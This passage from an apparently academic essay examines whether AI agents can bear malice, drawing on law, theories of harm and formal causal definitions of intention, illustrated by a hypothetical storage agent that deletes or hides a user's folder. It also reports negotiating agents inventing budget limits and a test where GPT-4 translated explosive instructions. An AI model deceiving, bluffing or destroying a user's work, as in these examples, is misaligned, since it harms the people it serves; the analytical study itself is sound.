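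These cases leave much of the law unsettled. As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. A Munich court has since held Google liable for AI-generated search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google is contesting the ruling, as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

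### Corporations and attributed intent

The law already attributes states of mind to things that have no minds. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court allowed a railway company to be convicted of its agents' crimes by treating their intentions as the company's. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court went further and approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. In law, a bank can therefore know something that no single person has ever known. Judge Adams applied a stricter rule to Google, because in libel the knowledge must belong to responsible individuals.

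In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay use corporations as a precedent for AI. They argue that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility and that courts have never needed it to describe an inner experience. In the contract case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm, supposedly as a joke, had to sell it because his conduct looked serious. Juries in criminal trials also usually infer intent from what the defendant did. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts may treat some AI conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another, without deciding whether the system is conscious.

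They separate this question of attribution from legal status. A company has legal status, so it can own property and appear in court. An AI system would have no such status, and its conduct would count towards the liability of those who built or deployed it, much as an employee's conduct can make an employer liable. If the storage agent destroyed Ana's work, the court might call the deletion intentional, but the office or the developer would pay.

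The researchers use two experiments to support their claim that AI agents show the outward signs of intent. In the first, an agent had to build a web server despite missing software, permission errors and corrupted files set up as obstacles. In fifty trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times and invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. An AI coding tool designed and ran both experiments and made the first evaluation with little human steering, so independent replication would be valuable. The results concern persistence and bluffing, and none of the agents had the goal of harming anyone.

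Gervais and Nay would have courts weigh five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how opaque its workings are
- how risky the setting is.

Only the first two factors describe the system's agency. The fourth, opacity, works against a functional definition of malice. Gervais and Nay count opacity in favour of attributing intent because victims cannot otherwise prove their case, but a functional definition is easiest to apply when the agent's workings are visible. Clear logs showing that the agent wanted Ana to lose her work would be the best evidence of malice, yet they would not support attributing intent under the opacity factor.

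Gervais and Nay also reject the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's proposal to hold AI systems directly liable for crimes, arguing that a system cannot be punished, deterred or shamed. They compare AI with animals. A court can hold an owner liable for an animal's bite if the owner knew the animal was dangerous, without deciding whether the animal meant any harm.

### The conscious human in the background

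Someone who believes that malice must be felt can accept all these rulings. "Malice" in *Bromage* and *Sullivan* is a term of art, and lawyers could have chosen another word. The courts developed these definitions for human defendants, so they never had to list experience as a requirement. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, defines recklessness as *conscious* disregard of a risk. Even a company's knowledge comes from conscious employees, and Gervais and Nay's own proposal puts a human or a company behind every machine.

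The point about terms of art holds for definitions that cover mercy killing and honest affection, since we can't learn from them what ill will is. But it doesn't apply to *Horrocks* or *Christie*, where judges were looking for ill will in the ordinary sense and identified it by the defendant's purpose. Those cases support the functional side more than the famous definitions do, because their test would distinguish an agent that wants Ana's loss from one that merely foresees it.

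The word "conscious" in the definition of recklessness does not settle whether the law requires experience either, since it may mean only having access to the information. Suppose a driver with super-blindsight, a condition Block imagined, knows that a pedestrian is on his left without any visual experience of her, and drives on anyway. A jury would be unlikely to acquit him because he lacked that experience. But he is still conscious in other respects, so the example shows only that he can know about this risk without visually experiencing it. It does not show that a being with no experience at all could know anything.

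## Harm, and what it takes to understand it

The judges in Cunningham's case asked whether he had foreseen harm to the woman next door. They did not have to define harm, because gas that half suffocates someone obviously harms her, but anyone defining malice has to ask what harm is. If malice means wanting another to be harmed, an agent can be malicious only if it has a desire about harm. Some philosophers doubt that an agent without feelings could understand harm well enough to want it.

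### Worse off than what?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm in 1984 as a setback to someone's interests. He separated welfare interests (basics such as health, freedom from severe pain and a minimal income) from ulterior interests (larger aims such as writing a good novel). Losing the folder sets back Ana's ulterior interests, and her welfare interests too if she lives on what the work earns. But a setback implies a comparison, and philosophers disagree about what to compare her situation with.

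*Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as a main contender among accounts of harm. On this account, an event harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Ana would still have her work if the agent had left the folder alone, so the deletion harmed her.

This account gives odd results in two kinds of case. The first is pre-emption, where one cause does damage that another would otherwise have done. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off, and the account implies that it did not harm him. The second is failure to benefit someone. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps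 them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. By the same reasoning, the storage agent would harm Ana every time it declined to do her a favour.

Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Others have tried to repair or replace the comparative account:

- Hanna (2016), in *Harm*, defends it against both problems.
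- Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a modified version that is meant to solve pre-emption.
- Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, define harm as a negative influence on well-being.
- Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, counts as harm either a loss of well-being over time or the presence of ill-being.

Unruh's proposal fits Ana's case easily, because she had the work yesterday and does not have it today, whatever else might have happened to it overnight.

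None of these accounts mentions what the cause of the harm feels, so a definition of malice that doesn't require the agent to have experience could use any of them. But the victim's feelings may matter. A reply to Hanna, also called *Harm*, argues that the comparative account only appears neutral about what well-being consists in. If well-being is a balance of pleasure over pain, then harming Ana means making her feel worse, and an agent that wants to harm her has a desire about her feelings. If well-being also includes getting what one wants, the agent can harm her by making her project fail.

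### Harm in a causal model

Two groups of researchers published formal definitions of harm in 2022, both using causal models. A causal model of the office might have one variable for whether the agent deletes the folder, another for whether the disk fails, and an equation that uses both to determine whether Ana's work survives. We can work out what would have happened if the agent had not deleted the folder by setting the first variable directly to "no" and solving the equations again.

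Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what the agent did with a default action, such as leaving the files alone. They measure how well off the person is by a number, her utility, and define the harm as

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

The expectation averages over the outcomes the default action might have had, given what actually happened. If the default would have left her worse off, the harm is zero and the difference counts as a benefit.

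Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but doctors prefer treatment 1, and the definition explains why. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 because it never kills anyone who would have lived. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it. Machine-learning researchers still use such comparisons. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, defines a "harm rate" as the proportion of individuals who do worse under an action than under an alternative, even though the action does better on average.

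Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility in place of a default action. It represents how well off the person could normally expect to be. An action harms her if

- her actual utility is below the default, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, that alternative would not have left her worse off. "Caused" has a technical meaning that deals with pre-emption. To test whether the heart attack killed Batman, we can hold some other facts fixed, including the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so the heart attack caused his death.

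We can apply this definition to Ana with invented numbers. Suppose her utility is 0.8 if the folder is intact, 0.2 if she loses it, 0 if she loses her whole account, and 1 if the folder is intact and the agent has also built her a search index that nobody promised her. The default is 0.8, because an employee can expect stored files to stay where she put them. In each case below, the agent has only two options.

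| What happens | Ana's actual utility | Her utility if the agent had done the other thing | Comparative account | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the folder, and nothing else threatened it | 0.2 | 0.8 | Harm | Strict harm |
| The agent deletes the folder a minute before a disk failure would have erased it | 0.2 | 0.2 | No harm | Strict harm |
| The agent deletes the folder to prevent a crash that would have wiped her account | 0.2 | 0 | No harm | Harm, but not strict |
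| The agent does not build the index | 0.8 | 1 | Harm | No harm |

In the disk-failure case, the agent had already deleted the folder, so the failure did not erase it. If we hold fixed that the failure did not erase the folder and remove the deletion, Ana's utility rises to 0.8, so the deletion caused her loss. In the crash case, we hold fixed that no crash occurred and get the same result, but the harm is not strict because doing nothing would actually have left her with 0. If the agent could also have moved her folder to a spare disk, the harm would be strict, because that option would have given her 0.8. In the index case, Ana is already at the default, so the agent only fails to benefit her.

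Whether the deletion harms Ana depends on the choice of default. Suppose she had saved her work in a folder that everyone knows the office clears every night. The default might then be 0.2, and the deletion would not harm her. Beckers and colleagues welcome this flexibility. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They think that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient may be using different defaults. The philosopher Norcross goes further and holds that no act really harms anyone, because whether an act counts as harm depends on context. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him.

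Each group also criticises the other's default. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient who then has a very rare and terrible reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm under the first definition, because he followed them. Richens and colleagues reply that a default utility has to change from case to case, and that some harmless actions count as harmful under the rival definition. They handle pre-emption by considering the harm an action does along a particular causal path. Their critics think this gives the modeller too much freedom in choosing the path.

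One advantage of measuring harm against a fixed default action is that it avoids circular rankings. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) shows that comparing three or more treatments in pairs, always preferring the one that does less harm relative to the other, can rank A over B, B over C, and C over A. With a fixed default, this can't happen because each option gets a single number.

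Once we can measure harm numerically, we can also describe an agent's attitude to it. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that maximises the person's utility minus λ times the harm. The agent is harm-averse if λ is positive, harm-indifferent if λ is zero and harm-seeking if λ is negative. A harm-seeking agent will make a person worse off overall in order to do her more harm. This defines a bad motive without referring to feeling. It doesn't yet define malice, because such an agent also gives positive weight to the person's utility and might do her a lot of good.

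The calculation for Ana's folder gives the same result in all five versions of the deletion, including version A, where a fault caused it. Whether she was harmed is a fact about her and the causes of her loss, but judging whether the agent was malicious requires knowing what role the harm had in its goals.

### Harm that never happens

Suppose that in version D, where the agent ranks outcomes in which Ana loses above the others, Ana has kept a copy of her work at home. The agent deletes the folder and believes it has destroyed the only copy. Ana's utility is still 0.8, so the agent has not harmed her under either formal definition. But it wanted and believed the same things as before, and it carried out the same plan. If malice is a kind of wanting, the agent is as malicious as it would have been if Ana had no copy.

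Theorists of evil disagree about similar cases, because most of them think an evil action must cause or allow significant harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who tries to detonate a bomb in a room full of innocent people but is stopped by the police. Some theorists call the attempt evil. Others say it reveals an evil character but is not an evil act, though either side can call the bomber malicious.

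The relevant harm is therefore the harm that the agent believes it is doing. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a quantity of this kind using the agent's internal model of the world rather than the true one. Given that a baseline decision turned out harmless, the quantity is the probability, according to that model, that a different decision would have led to a bad outcome. If Ana has a copy at home that the agent doesn't know about, its model might put the probability that deletion destroys her work at 1, while the true probability is 0. An agent that deleted her work in the false belief that she had a backup would harm her badly without expecting to.

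The question is harder when the agent knows that nobody will be hurt. In *Small-Scale Evil*, Stephen de Wijze (2018) imagines that Bert tortures and kills Sam, a lifelike robot that screams, bleeds and "dies" but feels nothing, in a secret dungeon. Bert knows that Sam feels nothing, he owns the robot, and no one ever finds out what he did. He enjoys it only because he pretends that Sam is a real, defenceless person, and he would torture a real person if he weren't afraid of getting caught. De Wijze calls this a small-scale evil. The philosopher Matthew Kramer holds that every evil act has some connection with severe harm, and de Wijze replies that pretending to hurt someone is not such a connection. An opponent can reply that Bert may be an evil person but that his act is not evil, because it harms nobody.

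Unlike the agent that Ana outwitted, which believed it was harming her, Bert does not believe he is harming Sam, so it would be strange to say that he bears Sam ill will. His malice, if he has any, is towards people in general, and the evidence for it is what he would do to them if he could get away with it. De Wijze also considers a Bert whose moral inhibitions would always stop him from hurting a human. That Bert might still wish people harm and resist the wish, or he might only enjoy the fantasy, and his behaviour in the dungeon would look the same either way.

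The case is less helpful for deciding whether malice requires feeling, because de Wijze relies on Bert's "malicious, sadistic pleasure" as well as his motives. Without the pleasure, Bert has no obvious reason to go down to the dungeon, since he knows that Sam cannot suffer. An unfeeling agent that wanted people to suffer would have no use for the robot except as practice. Its malice would be easier to recognise than Bert's in that respect, because it would not bother with pretence.

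In de Wijze's other example, whether the culprit wants to harm anyone depends on what he thinks harm is. An undertaker, Fred, follows a dead man's secret instructions to cook parts of his body in a stew and serve it to the mourners. They never find out, and Fred is delighted at having tricked them. De Wijze thinks the mourners suffer little or no harm, because harm typically involves pain, humiliation or anguish. Kramer would probably say that Fred has violated their dignity and so harmed them without their knowing. If Fred agrees with Kramer and wants to degrade the mourners, he wants to harm them, but if he agrees with de Wijze, he may only want to enjoy a horrible joke. A definition of malice has to specify whether the agent must want something that is actually harmful or only something the agent believes is harmful.

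### Predicting, classifying and understanding

An agent can know that Ana will lose her files without knowing that this is bad for her. It may predict the loss, classify it as harm, or understand why it is harm, and each requires more than the one before.

An agent needs only a model of the disk to predict the result of deleting the folder. Without representing Ana at all, it could work out that the folder will be empty and that no other copy exists.

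To classify the result as harm, the agent must also represent Ana, how well off she is, and how well off she would otherwise be. Richens and colleagues show what can happen without the last of these. Alice has invested $80, and her AI assistant can enlarge the investment, cancel it, or make a trade that earns her an extra $10 with certainty. An assistant that maximises her expected return but penalises variation in it never chooses the free $10. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment instead. It can predict her losses, but it does not separate the losses it causes from those the market would have caused anyway.

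The researchers prove, under mild assumptions, that this problem affects any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, and not on what would have happened otherwise. For each such objective, there is some change in the environment that would lead an agent pursuing it to do needless harm, even if the agent retrained. Their theorem is about agents that should avoid harm, but an agent that sought harm would presumably need counterfactual reasoning too. An agent that had only learned to produce empty folders would stop at a decoy and never look for Ana's real files.

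Understanding the harm requires the agent to know why losing the folder is bad for Ana. Semler, drawing on the philosopher Alison Hills, holds that someone who understands why a thing is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusions in similar but new cases. Suppose an agent trying to harm Ana can destroy either a large spreadsheet that she could rebuild in an afternoon or a short recording of her late father. An agent that classifies harm by file size would destroy the spreadsheet, while one that understands what matters to her would destroy the recording and could explain why returning it a year later would not make up for the time she had spent without it.

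Malice does not always require this much understanding. A child who wants to hurt her brother may have only a vague idea of why being hit is bad for him. But Baehr holds that a malevolent person must see the good in what she opposes, which requires more than prediction and at least some of the understanding Hills describes. Greater understanding also makes malice more dangerous, because the agent knows better what to target.

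### Pain in the third person

Véliz and others argue that an agent without feelings cannot reach this last stage. Applied to malice, their argument runs:

1. To want someone harmed, an agent must understand what is bad about harm for the victim.
2. The most important harms are bad for the victim because of how they feel.
3. Only a being that has felt something can understand that.
4. Therefore an agent that has never felt anything cannot want someone harmed, at least in these ways.

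The third premise is based on Véliz's view that understanding pain requires having felt it. For an algorithm that feels nothing, she argues, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. As Semler quotes her, it is enough "to have a sense of what pleasure and pain are", so the agent need not have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never broken a leg can get some idea of that pain from having burnt a finger, but a machine has no such experience to draw on.

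Semler also reports a related argument by Rodogno about the concept of moral wrong. Rodogno thinks that people can use this concept correctly only if they have learned when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares it with the concept of red. A blind woman with a device that gives her the light frequency of everything she touches could draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw. But according to Rodogno, she could not grasp why some colours seem happy and others calm, because that depends on how the colours look. Likewise, a being without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means.

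Rodogno's argument matters less for malice than Véliz's does, because an agent that wants to hurt somebody needs some idea of harm but need not think that hurting them is wrong. Rodogno's argument would apply to an agent that wanted to do something because it was wrong, as Augustine did when he stole the pears.

Semler replies that people have a first-person concept of pain, which comes from feeling it, and a third-person concept, which they use to think about pain in others. An agent without subjective experience could have the third-person concept. It could know that those in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations. It would also seem to be enough for the agent to choose the option that is worst for a victim.

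Semler compares Rodogno's blind woman with Mary, from Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about the world but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether Mary learns something new when she first sees red, but Semler observes that they generally assume she already has the concept of red. The blind woman can also learn that blue calms people and how it affects their brains. She might work out that red suggests anger because people associate it with fire and blood.

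Mary's case helps Semler less than it first appears to. Many people think Mary learns what red looks like when she leaves the room. Véliz can accept that Mary had the concept all along and still say that, for pain, the missing part is the important one. Someone who knew everything about pain except that it hurts would seem to have missed why anyone minds it.

Semler therefore turns to harms that people understand without having experienced them. We can see why it is bad to be a refugee without having been one. We know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Someone who has never been betrayed by a friend can still understand disloyalty well enough to avoid it. Experience can also mislead. A woman who has only been sad may wrongly assume she knows what depression is like, and a depressed friend would have reason to object. Semler cites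 the philosopher Lidal Dror's point that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what the hurt feels like.

These examples show that a person can understand a harm without having suffered that same harm, but everyone in them has felt something, so they do not show that understanding requires no experience at all. Semler acknowledges this objection and answers that anyone who thinks a small amount of experience is essential must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough to understand wrongness, and how some acquaintance with pain helps a person understand morality more broadly.

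The second question has a plausible answer, because a person who has felt pain has an example of what others want to avoid. The first is harder for Véliz. If an unfeeling agent lacked some ability, such as predicting which insult would hurt Ana most, researchers could test for it, and engineers might supply it without giving the agent feelings. If the agent lacked no ability, then "understanding" would just mean having had the experience, and Véliz would be assuming in her third premise what she needs to prove. She could answer that understanding is more than ability, as Mary's new knowledge may be, but she would then have to explain why malice requires more than ability.

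Semler separates cognitive empathy, which is representing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. According to research she cites, psychopaths have a lot of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy. A tormentor needs cognitive empathy to know what will hurt, while affective empathy would give him a reason to stop. So malice does not seem to need affective empathy, which is the kind an unfeeling agent must lack. But psychopaths have experiences of their own, so they are not examples of understanding without any feeling.

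The answer may also differ between harms. An agent must have some concept of agony to want Ana to be in agony, and Véliz's objection applies directly to that case. An agent that wants her project to fail needs the concept of a failed plan. In version E, Ana obstructed some of the storage agent's own plans when she cut its quota, and the agent could apply what it knows about obstructed plans to hers. Véliz might reply that a failed plan is bad for Ana only because she cares about it, and that the agent has never cared about anything, but that claim is more about desire than about understanding harm.

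Semler admits that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such an entity is possible is partly speculative. Her remaining support is the philosophical zombie, which is stipulated to use the word "wrong" exactly as a human does. That stipulation doesn't show whether anyone could build one. Malice may need less than moral understanding, so an agent could fall short of Semler's standard and still understand harm well enough to want it. Véliz lacks a decisive case too, because she cannot point to a being that has every ability on Hills's list but fails to understand harm because it has never felt anything.

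## Intending harm

An agent may understand harm well enough to want it and still never cause any. A clerk can wish for years that a rival's work would vanish and never plan to delete it. To act on such a wish, an agent also needs an intention, and researchers have written several precise definitions of intention for machines.

### What an intention adds to a desire

In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu quotes three facts about intentions that Bratman considers central: they control conduct, have inertia, and are used in further reasoning about what to do.

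Suppose that in version C, where the storage agent wants Ana out of the contest, it decides on Monday to delete her folder on Friday. This intention controls the agent's conduct, because the agent will delete the folder then unless something changes. The intention also has inertia, because the agent doesn't reopen the question every hour. And it directs the agent's reasoning during the week, when the agent has to work out how to get permission to delete the files and rules out options that would spoil the plan, such as agreeing on Wednesday to copy the whole disk to another building. A desire alone would do none of this, since the agent could want Ana to withdraw, also want to keep its storage record clean, and go on weighing the two indefinitely.

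Ordinary people seem to distinguish intentions from desires in a similar way. Malle and Knobe (2001) proposed that they do so by content, role in reasoning and degree of commitment. A farmer can want it to rain but can intend only their own actions, such as watering the field. Deliberation starts with desires and ends with a decision, which is the intention.

Philosophers disagree about whether an intention is a mental state separate from desires and beliefs. On the desire-belief model, intending to delete the folder is just having certain desires and beliefs. Bratman rejects this model as too reductive in *Two Faces of Intention*, while Sinhababu defends it and argues that it can explain Bratman's three facts. An engineer looking for the agent's intentions would need to find only its desires and beliefs if Sinhababu is right, but also its plans if Bratman is right. Neither view makes it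 harder to define intention by its function, since Bratman's three facts all describe what intentions do.

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque turned Bratman's account into formal logic. Their central notion is a persistent goal. An agent has one if it wants something to become true, believes it is not yet true, and will not give up the goal until it believes it has succeeded or that success is impossible. Such a goal would keep the agent in version D searching after it had deleted a decoy.

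Their logic also allows an agent to foresee a side effect without intending it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still uses this account, with the example of someone who goes to the fridge to eat and need not consider who will look for the same food later. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) goes further and denies that an agent intends everything its intention logically entails. It holds that the agent intends only what bears on the decision it is trying to make. For example, deleting Ana's folder may entail that the disk now holds an odd number of folders, but we wouldn't normally say that the agent intended an odd number.

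### Direct, oblique and ulterior intent

Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* starts from criminal law, so that what a programmer means by intent has some chance of matching what a court means. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- it could have acted differently
- it can observe or infer the result
- it foresees that its action can cause the result
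- it aims at the result.

An agent can intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. An agent also directly intends whatever it must bring about to achieve its aim, so in version C the agent directly intends Ana's loss.

An agent obliquely intends a result if it doesn't aim at that result but regards it as almost certain to follow, either from its action or from achieving its aim. Ashton includes the second condition to cover cases like that of a man who hides an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomb may well fail, so the passengers' deaths are not almost certain when he plants it. But they are almost certain if his plan works, so he obliquely intends them. This holds even if the police have sold him a fake bomb, because only his own estimate counts. In version B, where the agent deletes the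 folder to free disk space, it obliquely intends Ana's loss.

An agent has ulterior intent if it is already committed to acting in a certain way should some situation arise, and would then intend the result. A program that has stopped learning has a fixed policy, a rule that selects its action in every situation. If the storage agent's policy is to destroy Ana's work whenever she enters a contest, it has ulterior intent before she enters one. Ashton notes the awkward consequence that, under the UK's law on criminal attempts, such a program could count as committing a crime as soon as somebody deploys it.

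Under the second clause of Ashton's fourth condition, an agent also counts as aiming at a result if it had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause that result. This would be a problem in a definition of malice because it removes the distinction between direct and oblique intent. In version B, for example, the agent would count as aiming at Ana's loss because it could have left the folder alone. Ashton defends the clause as a description of what courts do when they cannot observe what the accused was thinking. An engineer can inspect the storage agent's internal workings, so a definition of malice can leave the clause out.

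### The test of the guaranteed outcome

Without that clause, we need another way to say what an agent aims at. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted if the action made no difference to that outcome. The paper assumes that the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so we can calculate what it would have done in that case.

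In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who is ahead of him in line for an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 units of utility to Louis, and Sibella's is worth nothing. He would still plant the bomb if Sibella were safe from it, but not if Rufus were, so he intends only Rufus's death. Now suppose that each death is worth 50. Louis would still plant the bomb if only one of them were safe, so testing each death separately implies that he intends neither. The researchers therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the action. Here that set contains both deaths, so Louis intends both.

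Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this work. They reach their definition in three steps.

1. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some alternative action would be just as good for it, provided that the alternative were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage standing if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were doomed anyway. He intends the payment and not the destruction of the car.
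2. An agent may act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes. She intends all three, because together they form the smallest set that explains the gift. She doesn't intend the newsletter that the charity starts sending her.
3. An agent intends an outcome only in the circumstances where its action makes the difference. A spy sends signals to lure submarines into minefields. If a signal never arrives and a submarine strays into a minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this.

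The formal version uses a causal model with three kinds of variable: the agent's decision, the events that may follow, and the utility that the agent gets from them. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as π would have made it,

and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances satisfies the inequality.

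We can apply this to the storage agent, using invented payoffs. In version B, free space is worth 10 to the agent. In version C, Ana's withdrawal from the contest is worth 10, and she withdraws if and only if she loses her work. In both versions, the agent has a mild preference against her loss, which has a payoff of −2. In version D, where the agent simply ranks her loss above her success, the loss is worth 5.

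| | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it alone, with Ana's loss guaranteed anyway | −2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 |
| Does the agent intend her loss? | No | Yes | Yes |

The third row shows what the agent intends in each case. Suppose a virus is about to corrupt Ana's files without making them any smaller. In version B, the agent still needs the space, so it still prefers to delete them. But if free space were guaranteed, leaving the folder alone would be worth 10, which is more than 8, so the agent intends to free up space. In version C, the virus would make Ana withdraw, so the agent would have no reason left to act.

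Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the model contains a chain of causes from the agent's decision, through that outcome, to the agent's utility. But such a chain doesn't prove intent. For example, Version B contains one, because the agent's decision causes Ana's loss, which lowers the agent's utility.

### Whose model, and which alternatives

The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him that way, because he believed the pedestrian was somebody else. Likewise, if the agent in version D cleared out a folder named "temp" without knowing that it held Ana's work, it would bring about what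 it wanted without intending to.

An agent also cannot intend what it believes it cannot influence. In version D, the agent might rank a flood in Ana's flat very highly, but it cannot intend the flood. Ward and colleagues criticise the 2018 definition for allowing such intentions. In their example, a video recommendation app profits most when users fall asleep with the app running, but it cannot cause this. Under the 2018 definition, the app could intend that outcome simply because it is the best one possible.

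The verdict also depends on which variables the model contains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it hits and kills a man whose body stops it. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person counts as intending the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the person counts as intending the death too.

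Version C has the same problem. Ana might withdraw because her folder looks empty on the day she opens it, whether or not the work is gone for good. If the agent's model distinguishes the folder looking empty from the work being gone, the agent intends only to make the folder look empty. An engineer could test whether the model makes this distinction by giving the agent a way to hide the folder until the contest is over. With the payoffs above, an agent that understood this option would take it, because it would gain 10 instead of 8.

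Comparing the action with the wrong alternative can hide spite. Suppose the agent needs space and can get it by deleting either Ana's folder or a folder of the same size belonging to her colleague Ben. To the agent, free space is worth 10, the effort of deleting a folder is worth -2, and Ana's loss is worth 1. Deleting her folder is then worth 9, deleting Ben's is worth 8, and doing nothing is worth 0. If we compare deleting Ana's folder only with doing nothing, the agent intends only to free space, because if the space were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is more than 9. If we compare it with deleting Ben's folder, the agent gets the space either way, so it intends Ana's loss. Both definitions leave the set of alternatives open, so anyone using them to look for malice should include an option that serves the same purpose but harms someone else.

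### Intended harm without malice

Versions C and D get the same verdict in the table because the test covers harm both as a means and as an end, although in version C the agent would prefer Ana to keep her work if she withdrew anyway. A pickpocket intends his victim to lose a wallet, since he gains nothing otherwise, but he may bear the victim no ill will and might even be sorry. Anyone who agrees with Adams that malice is opposition to the good for its own sake must therefore add a condition about what the agent ultimately wants.

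Malice doesn't require intention either, if malice is just wanting someone else to be harmed. An agent like the one in version D that has lost its access to the disk can still rank Ana's loss above her success without planning anything. Baehr requires malevolence to be active, so he might hesitate to call that agent malevolent, though he requires only a tendency to attempt the harm.

### Tests on learning agents and language models

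Researchers often cannot directly observe a real system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition. It requires only that the agent change its policy when somebody fixes the outcome in advance. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always finds the best policy, however its environment changes, and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so.

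They first applied the behavioural test to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end, so it had never intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course to reach it, so they did intend to get it.

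They then tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", as an agent that intends the means to its end would.

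In a stranger example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Since GPT-4 changed its behaviour when the user already had the knowledge, the behavioural test implies that it had intended to give him that knowledge. The researchers offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions at first, so it helped without intending the result, much as Louis killed his uncle. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the word for the explosive shifted its priorities from being helpful to being harmless.

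If the first explanation is right, the test misclassified caution as a dangerous intention, because a sentence in a prompt that fixes an outcome also gives the model new information. These were single demonstrations on a long-outdated model, and the researchers judged for themselves whether two answers differed in meaning. The demonstrations are good evidence that the test can be applied to language models, but they don't show how often it gives the right answer.

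Later work has used the definition and proposed alternatives. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts it to separate deception from accidental misleading and calls it "behavioral rather than mentalistic", which is true only of the behavioural version, since the original depends on the agent's beliefs and utilities. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) had already adapted the 2018 definition to situations with several decision-makers. This adaptation would suit version C better than the table does, because Ana's withdrawal is her own decision and not an automatic effect of losing her files.

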